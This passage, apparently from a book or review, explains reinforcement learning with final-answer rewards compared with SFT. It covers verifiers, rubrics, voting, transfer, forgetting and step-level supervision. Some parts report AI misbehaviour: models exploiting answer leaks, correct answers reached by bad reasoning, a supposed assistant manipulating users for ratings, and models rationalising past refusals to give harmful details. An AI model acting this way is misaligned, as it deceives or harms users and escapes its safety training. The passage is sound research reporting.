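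DeepSeek used this reward for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which it released in April 2025, three months after R1. This kind of training needs only a precise statement of what to prove, which is even less than an answer key. The weak point is then the statement, which someone has to translate from ordinary mathematical language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the model can receive the full reward for proving something easier than the intended theorem.

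Few other fields have a checker that strict. For creative writing, editing and role-play, DeepSeek used reward models trained on ranked responses. A treatment plan, a legal strategy or a history essay can be good in many ways, and two experts may disagree about which version is better. Developers have tried several substitutes for the reference answer so that they can train models on such work.

### Making questions that a program can check

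One approach is to turn existing material into questions with short, definite answers. Chandak and colleagues did this with 248,321 news articles. A language model wrote three questions from each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and then picked the best one from each article. After further filters, 52,183 questions remained, or 7% of the original number.

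Most answers are names or places, so the model can't guess correctly half the time, as it can on yes-or-no questions. The main danger was leakage, because over 40% of the selected questions gave away something about the answer. A model trained on the uncorrected questions became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the hints. PubMedQA had a different problem. A program could check plenty of its questions, but the model learned little from them. Rewriting text as questions also favours facts that fit in a few words. For example, a news article about a coup becomes a question about who took power, which leaves out the reasons for the coup.

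A program can also generate the questions and answers together. DeepSeek's logic problems include ciphers, arithmetic puzzles and grid puzzles about who lives in which house, some of which come from such generators. The supply is unlimited and the answer key is almost always right. But if a program can already solve every puzzle, training a language model on them is useful only if the skill carries over to problems that no program can solve. It may not carry over even to slightly bigger versions of the same task, as the larger quantum circuits show.

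### Rubrics in place of an answer

A rubric lists what a good response should do. A second language model scores the response against the list, so the developer needs no reference answer. Rubrics can also be used when the outcome won't be known until later. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecasting agent on 680 questions with a judge that scores each stage of the agent's work. The judge sees only that stage and the beliefs the agent brought into it, so it can score the stage before anyone knows the outcome.

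Model judges make errors, and the rubrics they apply may also be vague or reward the wrong thing. In *DE-Venus*, a set of tools for training with few reliable answers, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a medical assistant that had to be accurate, safe and kind. They suspected that some of its 7,504 rubrics were bad, so they removed the 28% on which the model's reward had not risen between its first and second pass through the data. On a scale where response quality before training is 100, training on all the rubrics raised quality to 104.6, and training on the filtered set raised it to 102.7. The filter saved work but evidently removed some good rubrics too.

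### The likelihood of a known good answer

Many datasets contain a good reply to each question but no way to check other replies automatically. Native Reasoning Training (Wang et al., February 2026) needs no verifier because it rewards reasoning traces that make the known reply more probable.

The details of the reward matter a great deal. Suppose that the known reply to the Weng problem is a sentence of ten tokens. The model finds nine of them easy and gives each a probability of 0.9, but it gives the number 10 only 0.1. One trace works out the wage and raises that token to 0.9. Another does no arithmetic and only makes the model certain of the nine easy tokens. The table compares three ways of combining the ten probabilities into a reward:

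| Way of combining | No trace | Trace that only settles the wording | Trace that works out the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Average weighted towards difficult tokens | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The ordinary average gives the useless trace a higher score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an earlier method that used this average collapsed into short, repetitive reasoning. A single improbable token sharply lowers the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product). The weighted average weights each token by minus the log of its probability without a trace, so in this example the number 10 counts for about 70% of the total.

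With Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted version had a mean score of 56.2 across nine tests, compared with 50.8 for the ordinary average and 46.0 for SFT on the same replies. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its lead over SFT was smaller (39.9 to 36.4), and the three earlier methods scored lower than SFT.

This approach could in principle use any archive of good letters, summaries or advice. However, it treats the stored reply as the only standard, so a reasoning trace that leads to an equally good but differently worded reply may earn little reward. If the stored reply is wrong, the model learns to produce reasoning that supports it.

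### Agreement among the model's own attempts

A developer with questions but no answers can use majority voting, which treats the model's most common answer as the reference answer. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one; otherwise, training reinforces the most common mistake. In the eight attempts at the Weng problem, for example, 600 would win the vote and be rewarded as if the answer key were wrong.

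Yang and colleagues tested voting with Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics questions. The model averaged 42.7% on six mathematics tests after training without any reference answers, compared with 46.7% after training with all of them. Rahman and colleagues' experiments suggest that voting helps much less when a model has weaker preparation in mathematics. Rewarding the model for confidence avoids the vote, but it can also reward wrong answers, because a model can be confident and wrong.

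A few real answers help identify which majority votes to trust. In the same test, Yang and colleagues kept 10% of the answers and used a method called GeoMin to select from the remaining questions. GeoMin compares the model's internal activity during right and wrong attempts at the labelled questions, then keeps the unlabelled questions where the activity behind the majority answer resembles that of the right attempts. The model trained this way averaged 47.9%, slightly better than when it was trained with every answer.

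They also tried it on a business problem, in which a model assigns online borrowers to a range of credit limits. There were 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The scores are relative to training on the labelled cases alone:

| Use of the 1,000 unlabelled cases | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Majority vote | 97 |
| Reward for confidence | 97 |
| Keep cases whose pass rates develop like those of labelled cases | 111 |
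| GeoMin | 114 |

The extra cases made the results worse until the good votes were separated from the bad. The company withheld the actual scores, so an outsider can't tell whether 14 points on this scale is a large improvement. The labels also seem to be people's judgements about the right range rather than a record of who repaid, so the model would learn to match the lender's judgements.

### What people are now paid to make

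When training needed written solutions, companies paid experts to write them. Training on rewards needs tasks, a place to carry them out and a grader, a combination the industry calls an environment. In the forecasting environment that Afifi and colleagues built, for example, each task has a question, a cutoff date and rules for settling the answer. The model gets up to ten turns and three web searches, along with tools for reading pages and looking up financial data, all limited to information available by the cutoff date. If the model never answers, it gets a reward of 0.55, which is less than the 0.75 it would get for saying 50%, so that it doesn't benefit from stalling.

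Building a grader can take as much ingenuity as creating the tasks. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites that don't publish their tests, so it had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. The team then used contestants' correct submissions to throw out faulty tests, and thousands of incorrect submissions, which nobody would want a model to imitate, to find the tests that catch mistakes.

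In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The shift from written reasoning to final-answer rewards is incomplete in work like this, because a finished financial model is a worked example as well as something to grade against.

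### Who gains and who does not

Organisations that already hold a large number of reliable results gain the most. Examination boards and software companies are in the best position, because their answers are definite and the checks already exist. Laboratories with years of consistent measurements are close behind, as are hospitals that can link a patient's first visit to a confirmed diagnosis, if the law and the patients allow it. Even a good archive is of limited use to a model that can't yet solve any of the problems in it. The 8B Llama model, for example, failed all five attempts on 43% of the US licensing questions.

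Four kinds of field gain much less:

- **Late results.** A pension reform may take thirty years to succeed or fail. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains forecasting agents on live questions and rewards them once the events are settled, which is practical for next week's election but not for the reform.
- **Rare results.** There have been too few financial crises and pandemics to fill a training set, and the luck in each outcome makes a small set even less informative.
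- **Private results.** Most legal settlements are confidential. Access can also close later, as it has in news, where Reuters and the Associated Press now block even the non-profit archive that Chandak and colleagues used.
- **Disputed results.** If two doctors would choose different treatments, an answer key records only which of them wrote it.

Some archives that look complete are missing outcomes for many cases or cover some topics too heavily. A bank knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A hospital has confirmed diagnoses mainly for patients who were ill enough to need the test. Prediction markets have thousands of settled questions, but far too many are about American politics. A model trained on these records learns from the cases that somebody chose to follow up, and no grader can supply the outcomes of the rest.

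## How adapted models do on tasks they were not trained for

Developers who train a model on mathematics questions often hope it will improve at other tasks too. Studies of the model's other abilities tend to mix the question of whether training on one task improves performance on others (transfer) with the question of whether it damages abilities the model already had (forgetting). Both can happen in the same model. After training on mathematics, it might get better at programming but worse at following instructions.

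Researchers look for both effects by testing a model before and after training on out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from the training tasks in rules, subject or form. A higher score after training suggests transfer, and a lower one suggests forgetting. But a score can also fall because the model has stopped answering in the format the test requires. This matters a great deal in several of the best-known comparisons.

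### The same game with different rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the debate's slogan, tested models on changed versions of two tasks they had been trained on. In the first, the model got four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card's number once and equaled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the second, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" during training, and with turns such as "slightly left" in the test.

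Chu and colleagues first trained Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision with SFT. They then gave one copy of the resulting model more SFT and trained another with PPO and an outcome reward, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Task with changed rules | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
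| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are shares of games solved, and the navigation scores are shares of single steps taken correctly. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, while SFT lowered them. The gains in the card game are small, though, and the model still solves only 15% of games under the new rule. The sharp drops after SFT are more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning.

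Changing the pictures instead of the rules produced larger gains. After training on black cards only, the reinforcement learning copy raised its score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT copy fell to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the scores on routes in other cities were 77.8% and 11.1%, from a start of 16.7%. (Those percentages would fit a test of just 18 routes, so the exact sizes shouldn't carry much weight.)

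The slogan omits how much the reinforcement learning runs depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a copy of the model that SFT had already overtrained on the old rule.

Unlike in ordinary RLVR, the verifier's feedback on a wrong answer also went into the prompt in these runs, and the model could try again. For the same computation, reinforcement learning improved the score under the changed card rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten tries per problem but only 0.48 points with one, so some of the transfer came from practice at correcting mistakes.

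### Old habits under new instructions

The SFT copy scored 1.3% on text navigation, probably because it kept answering with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Poor navigation alone would not explain a score this low, since random guessing among a handful of moves would do better.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They applied SFT to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 card games and 3,981 Sokoban moves that included answers but no reasoning. The Sokoban training data always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but a test prompt might say that 1 means up and 2 means down. As SFT went on, success under such new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

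To find out why, the researchers gave the models prompts that asked for the new commands, but accepted only the old ones when scoring. On Sokoban, the models did about as well on this test as on ordinary puzzles. They could still play, but they had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

Lin and colleagues remedied this by changing the training data, without using a reward. They replaced the four commands in each Sokoban record with random words and stated what each word meant. In the card data, they varied the values of the face cards. The models then did much better under instructions they had never seen and kept most of their skill on the familiar version. They also failed the trick test, which was the desired result.

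Even with varied prompts, SFT on answers alone did badly on harder problems (larger Sokoban grids, puzzles with two boxes and games with five cards). When Lin and colleagues added reasoning traces to the varied prompts, SFT matched or beat their reinforcement learning baselines on both new instructions and harder problems.

Those traces came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on each of the two tasks. The researchers sampled 16 attempts per question and kept the correct ones. Their result shows that SFT can transfer a general skill from one model to another. But the teacher acquired that skill through reward training, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have skipped that step.

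### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and GRPO on tasks closer to what most people use models for than card games and box puzzles. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with each method. For SFT, they used reasoning traces generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. For GRPO, they used only the reference answers. Each row below averages four tests.

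| Tests | Before training | SFT on traces | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, programming, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 as GRPO's average for other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0, which still leaves GRPO ahead.

Nearly all of SFT's apparent gain on other reasoning tasks comes from a single planning test. Both SFT and GRPO raised the score on that test from 10.7 to more than 65, a jump so large that the untrained model may simply have been giving its answers in the wrong format. Without the planning test, the average gain is 0.9 points for SFT and 9.5 for GRPO. In programming, SFT lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while GRPO raised it to 40.6.

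The bottom row needs the same scrutiny. One of its tests, HaluEval, asks whether a text contains invented information, and the only permitted answers are yes and no. The SFT model scored 2.3. Random guessing would score about 50, so ignorance can't explain the result. The model must have failed to give a plain yes or no that the scoring program could read. The untrained model and the GRPO model also scored below 50, at 35.7 and 40.7. Failing to answer in the requested form is a real defect, but it is different from losing knowledge. Another test in the group measures this defect directly by checking whether a model obeys explicit instructions. The score on that test fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT and was 70.0 after GRPO.

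Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. They measured this with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

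The index can be misleading when a model barely improves in mathematics, because that small gain is the denominator. A second SFT model, trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode turned off, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, against 79.6 for GRPO, both for this reason and because its planning score had started so low. The published models also differ in size, data and starting point, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

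### A dip, then a recovery

Ren and colleagues suspected that such studies had stopped SFT too early. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. They then ran training for eight passes and tested the model along the way. Here are the scores for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Test | Before training | After one pass | After eight passes |
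|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 76.8% | 81.9% | 90.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 37.5% | 27.3% | 48.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.8% | 45.8% | 56.6% |

After eight passes of SFT on mathematics, the model did better than at the start on all four tests, although only slightly better in programming and instruction following. Someone who stopped after one pass would conclude that this training harms performance on all other tasks.

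Response length helps explain the dip. A quarter of the way through the first pass, the average response to a MATH-500 problem had grown from about 900 tokens to 24,300, and accuracy had dropped to 44.4%. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses must have hit it before reaching an answer. By the end, the average was 6,600 tokens. The model evidently learned to write long responses before it learned to use the extra length well.

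Bigger models gained more from the same data. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in science. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never recovered. Its science score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%, and it was still writing 16,800 tokens per mathematics problem at the end of training.

Repeating problems also helped. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on the 2024 AIME, while one pass through 20,000 problems gave 48.0%. But training with a high learning rate that never came down eventually made the model worse.

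What the solutions contained mattered even more than how often the model went through them. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on several datasets of the same size:

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| SFT on long traces with short solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
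| SFT on the short solutions alone | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| SFT on human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| SFT on long traces from a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| GRPO | 19.7% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 65.9% |

All the rows except the number game use the same mathematics questions. The short solutions still show their steps and omit only the exploration that came first, which, as noted earlier, accounts for most of the gain in mathematics. In the number game, Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using only basic arithmetic. Traces from it still raised the AIME score to 41.7%, so much of what transferred was probably the method of trying something, checking it and going back if it fails. The transfer was weaker in another model, InternLM2.5-20B, whose AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

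The human solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps, lowered all four scores. This is a concern for anyone planning SFT on an existing archive of worked solutions. It may also explain some of SFT's poor reputation, since Ren and colleagues note that researchers often use this dataset to study how SFT generalises.

GRPO did worse than SFT on long traces in every column of the table. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general, because they matched the number of updates, not the amount of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. Their GRPO run also looks weak, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% on the same AIME test using GRPO and the same starting model, though they trained on different questions. A second version of Ren and colleagues' run, which rewarded correct formatting even when the answer was wrong, scored slightly better on following instructions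 (69.7%) and slightly worse on reasoning.

### Giving SFT as many attempts

Most comparisons give SFT one solution per question, while reinforcement learning gets eight or more attempts at each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the number of attempts in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each. For SFT, they first used one correct solution per question, then 138,264 attempts, as many as in the GRPO run. SFT trained on all of these attempts in the same way, including the 98,641 that ended in a wrong answer.

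The attempts came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained with GRPO. The untrained model averaged 33.8 over 12 tests outside mathematics, and the GRPO model averaged 43.8.

| Source of the SFT data | One correct solution per question | As many attempts as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
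| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 70% of its data from the GRPO-trained copy in the smaller dataset and 90% in the larger one. SFT on this mixture scored higher than GRPO.

The wrong attempts did no harm, much as in the earlier experiment on solutions with wrong answers. Two other models judged samples of these attempts and found mostly correct reasoning in 82% and 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4. Training repeatedly on fewer attempts, with the same amount of computation, did worse.

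That last result seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repeating training examples helps more than adding new ones. One possible reason is that a larger model wrote their traces, and a student model needs several passes to learn from text so unlike its own. Attempts from a trained copy of the same model are easier to learn from, so new ones help more than repeats.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the rare solution methods it contains. They had a language model label the methods in each attempt, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which gave 138 methods in total. One attempt per question from the GRPO-trained copy covered 101 of these, and eight attempts covered 132. When they left rare methods out of the training data, the number of correct responses using such methods on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from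 108 to 40.

They also prove a result about a very simple model with one attention layer. Each question has *K* correct methods, each linked to its own clue, and the SFT data mostly shows one of them. A new test question contains the clue for only one method. Up to constants, the chance of a wrong answer is:

$$\text{after RL:}\;\; \frac{1}{K^{3}} \qquad\qquad \text{after SFT:}\;\; \begin{cases} 1/K^{3} & \text{if the method's share of the data is at least } 1/\log K \\ \text{at least } 1/2 & \text{if its share is at most } 1/K \end{cases}$$

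Reinforcement learning does well in this proof because it raises the total probability of all correct answers and ends up learning every method equally. But the proof assumes that the exact average reward is available. Real training runs estimate it from a few attempts, and the model's outputs often become less varied, as the pass@k comparisons showed.

### How well this reply holds up

SFT roughly matched GRPO. Its 0.6-point lead is about the size of the statistical error from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary. When they ran the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5.

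SFT's best results also depended on GRPO, because at least half of the data in the best mixtures came from a model already trained with GRPO, as did Lin and colleagues' traces. With data from Qwen3-14B alone, which a developer could get without any reward training, SFT stayed about 7 points behind GRPO even with the full number of attempts.

Formatting distorts this study's results as well. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45.7% after GRPO. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so even random guessing should score around 10%. The most likely cause of the 1.1% score is that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the responses.

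The effect on the averages is large. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it make up two of the 12 tests. Without them, the models trained on one solution per question compare with GRPO like this:

| Training | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the GRPO-trained copy's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the best mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
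| GRPO | 43.8 | 44.7 |

GRPO's lead over SFT on the stronger model's solutions shrinks from about 9 points to 3, and its lead over the mixture nearly disappears. Much of its apparent advantage in generalisation came from delivering answers more reliably on an unfamiliar test. This weakens the original claim about SFT. It also weakens the reply, because some of the improvement from larger datasets may have come from fixing the same formatting problem.

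### What models forget

The evidence on forgetting is more consistent. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the instruction-following model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured forgetting in the language model with six unrelated tests of common sense, factual knowledge, programming and instruction following.

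Models trained with gentle settings learn less and also forget less, so comparing one run of each method would prove little. The researchers instead trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. For the same improvement on the new task, scores on the old tests stayed nearly level with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT. The difference was greatest in mathematics. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no drift penalty, so such a penalty can't explain why it forgot less.

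Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that would predict how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. The best predictor was the distance between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on questions from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The distance between the starting model and the trained model is large if the trained model rarely gives responses that the starting model gave often. A developer can track this distance during training without a test for every old ability. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

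In one experiment, a small network was trained to look at a handwritten digit and name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Forgetting was measured by how well the network could still recognise pictures of clothing. The shift in its answers on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far its parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but SFT on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the network's original guesses caused less. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model ends up giving, regardless of the training method.

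### Why learning from its own attempts keeps a model close

The Weng problem shows how two models can both become perfect at a task and end up at different distances from the start. Suppose that the starting model solves it a quarter of the time, usually by finding the pay per minute and sometimes by converting 50 minutes to 5/6 of an hour:

| Way of answering | Starting model | Wrong attempts removed | SFT on the 5/6-hour solution |
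|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per minute, correct | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 5/6 of an hour, correct | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance from the starting model | 0 | 1.39 | 3.00 |

Both trained models always answer 10. The one in the middle column keeps the old preference between the two methods, while the SFT model has dropped the method it used to favour. The distances come from a short calculation. Let *p* be the starting model, *P* its pass rate, *p*₊ the starting model with its wrong attempts removed and the rest scaled up, and *q* any model that is always right. Then:

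$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{+}) + \log \frac{1}{P}$$

The last term, which is log 4 (about 1.39) in this example, is the same for every such *q*, and the first is zero only if *q* equals *p*₊. Removing the wrong attempts is therefore the smallest change that gives a perfect score.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly takes small steps of this kind. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting model, among those the network can represent. SFT's endpoint depends on the dataset and can be much further from the start. The proof measures distance in the opposite direction from the formula that best predicts forgetting, but in the image experiment both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

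This also suggests why reinforcement learning on a fixed card rule didn't cause the collapse that SFT did. In training, an attempt gets the same reward whether the model takes the rule from the prompt or from memory, so there is little pressure on the model to ignore the rule in the prompt.

To separate the effect of using the model's own attempts from the effect of learning from wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on the chemistry questions with four methods:

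| Text used in training | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current attempts | Filtered attempts: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Text fixed in advance | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO trains a model to prefer correct responses over wrong ones, here using text from outside sources. The two methods in the top row behaved alike, and so did the two in the bottom row. The difference therefore came from on-policy data, meaning text the model writes in its current state during training, rather than from learning from wrong attempts. An earlier study by Lai and colleagues had attributed it to the wrong attempts. The new experiment is cleaner, but it covers only one task and one model with 3 billion parameters.

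### Reward, on-policy data or quantity

Training on final-answer rewards limits forgetting mainly because the data is on-policy, meaning the model wrote it. The reward only determines which attempts are reinforced. Other methods that train on the model's own writing, such as on-policy distillation, should also limit forgetting.

The causes of transfer are harder to separate. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, going from one solution per question to the full number of attempts added 1.8 points with Qwen3-14B's data and 5.0 points with the GRPO-trained copy's data. At full quantity, switching from Qwen3-14B's data to the copy's added 7.0 points. Quantity therefore helped much more when the data resembled the model's own writing. But resemblance can't explain all 7 points, because training on the reward had already improved the copy that wrote the data.

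Running SFT on many attempts from the untrained model would help separate the effect of the reward from that of on-policy data. Chaudhry's experiment did this for one kind of task, and SFT fell well short of GRPO. This suggests that the new skill comes from repeatedly applying the reward to fresh attempts. On-policy data limits the damage to old skills during training. Once a reward-trained model exists, SFT on many of its attempts can copy most of the result.

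Training with a reward does not guarantee general skill. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama memorised the answers to eight questions under GRPO. The model that Ip and colleagues trained on small quantum circuits still failed on slightly larger ones after GRPO.

### Losing the habit of refusing

Ren and colleagues' SFT models improved at most things after eight passes, but they became much less safe. The researchers gave each model 300 harmful requests, covering areas such as weapons, fraud and malicious software, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base gave a fully harmful response to 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after SFT on the short mathematics solutions, and 53.7% after SFT on long traces for the same problems.

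None of the training data was about harmful subjects, and the two datasets had the same questions and final solutions, so the difference must come from the exploratory reasoning. The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long traces, a typical response began with a warning, reasoned that the request could be "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details with caveats. A program that searched for such phrases found this pattern in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after SFT on short solutions and 67.3% after SFT on long traces. During training on long traces, the rates of this pattern and of harmful responses rose and fell almost exactly together.

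Ren and colleagues suggest that this is a kind of transfer. In their account, the model learns from the traces to keep looking for a way around an obstacle, which is useful in a hard mathematics problem. When the request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse, so it looks for a way around that.

The search for phrases is crude, and the correlation doesn't prove that the rationalising causes the harmful answers. The models were base models, without the safety training a commercial chatbot would have had. The results also don't show that reward training is safer, because the comparison with GRPO didn't include harmful requests. Staying close to the starting model should help preserve refusals, but a mathematics reward favours persistence and never gives the model credit for declining to answer.

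## What a final-answer reward does not check

The reasoning trace in an SFT record shows what somebody considered a good solution, including which steps it needs and how fully to explain them. Deleting the trace removes that information, and the reference answer can't replace it.

These two attempts at the Weng problem would earn the same reward:

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour, and 12 × 5/6 = 10. | 10 | 1 |
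| An hour has 60 minutes and Weng worked 50. 60 − 50 = 10, so she earned 10 dollars. | 10 | 1 |

The subtraction ignores the wage and gives 10 by coincidence. If these are the only two attempts with the right answer in a group of eight, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes both the subtraction and the conversion more likely.

Training on other questions corrects some of this. If Weng had worked for 30 minutes, the subtraction would give 30 dollars instead of the correct 6, and the attempt would score 0. A habit that usually leads to wrong answers should therefore disappear. But the reward does not discourage bad reasoning that does not change the answer, such as a garbled explanation or a justification written after the model has in effect already settled on 10.

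### Wrong steps behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind counted wrong answers and wrong steps separately. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. One was SFT on the written solutions, and the other was a form of STaR, which fine-tunes the model on its own solutions that end in the right answer. The model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the team picked one. For each version of the model, human raters looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right answers.

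| Training | How the team picked a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from the reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

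Final-answer training came close to SFT on accuracy, although it used one to four tokens of supervision per question and SFT used hundreds. But nearly a fifth of its right answers had a wrong step in their reasoning. The raters often disagreed about what counts as wrong. After final-answer training, both raters found a mistake in the reasoning for 7.9% of the right answers, and at least one did for 31.7%. After SFT, the figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. SFT led to fewer mistakes by both measures, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

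One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day and 12 in total, but its explanation of the last step included the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day". A final-answer reward does not penalize this error because the final answer is correct.

The reward model in the lower rows is a second network that reads a solution and predicts, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. It was trained only on final-answer labels, with no labels for individual steps. Even so, its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. Rewarding the main model for high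 scores from the reward model, instead of for right answers, cut the share with wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%.

A wrong step in arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong, so a right answer is fairly good evidence that the steps were right. This may not hold in other subjects. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction ratings might earn high ratings by manipulating the users.

### Paying people to judge the steps

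Researchers call feedback on each step process supervision, and feedback on the result alone outcome supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected process supervision on a much larger scale. People read model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They had the final answer but no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

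Before the main round of labelling, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems. The researchers included more test problems during the main round and removed labellers whose accuracy slipped. The full dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 of those labels were usable for training. The paper calls the process expensive but gives no price. If labelling each solution took five minutes, the total would be about 8,500 hours.

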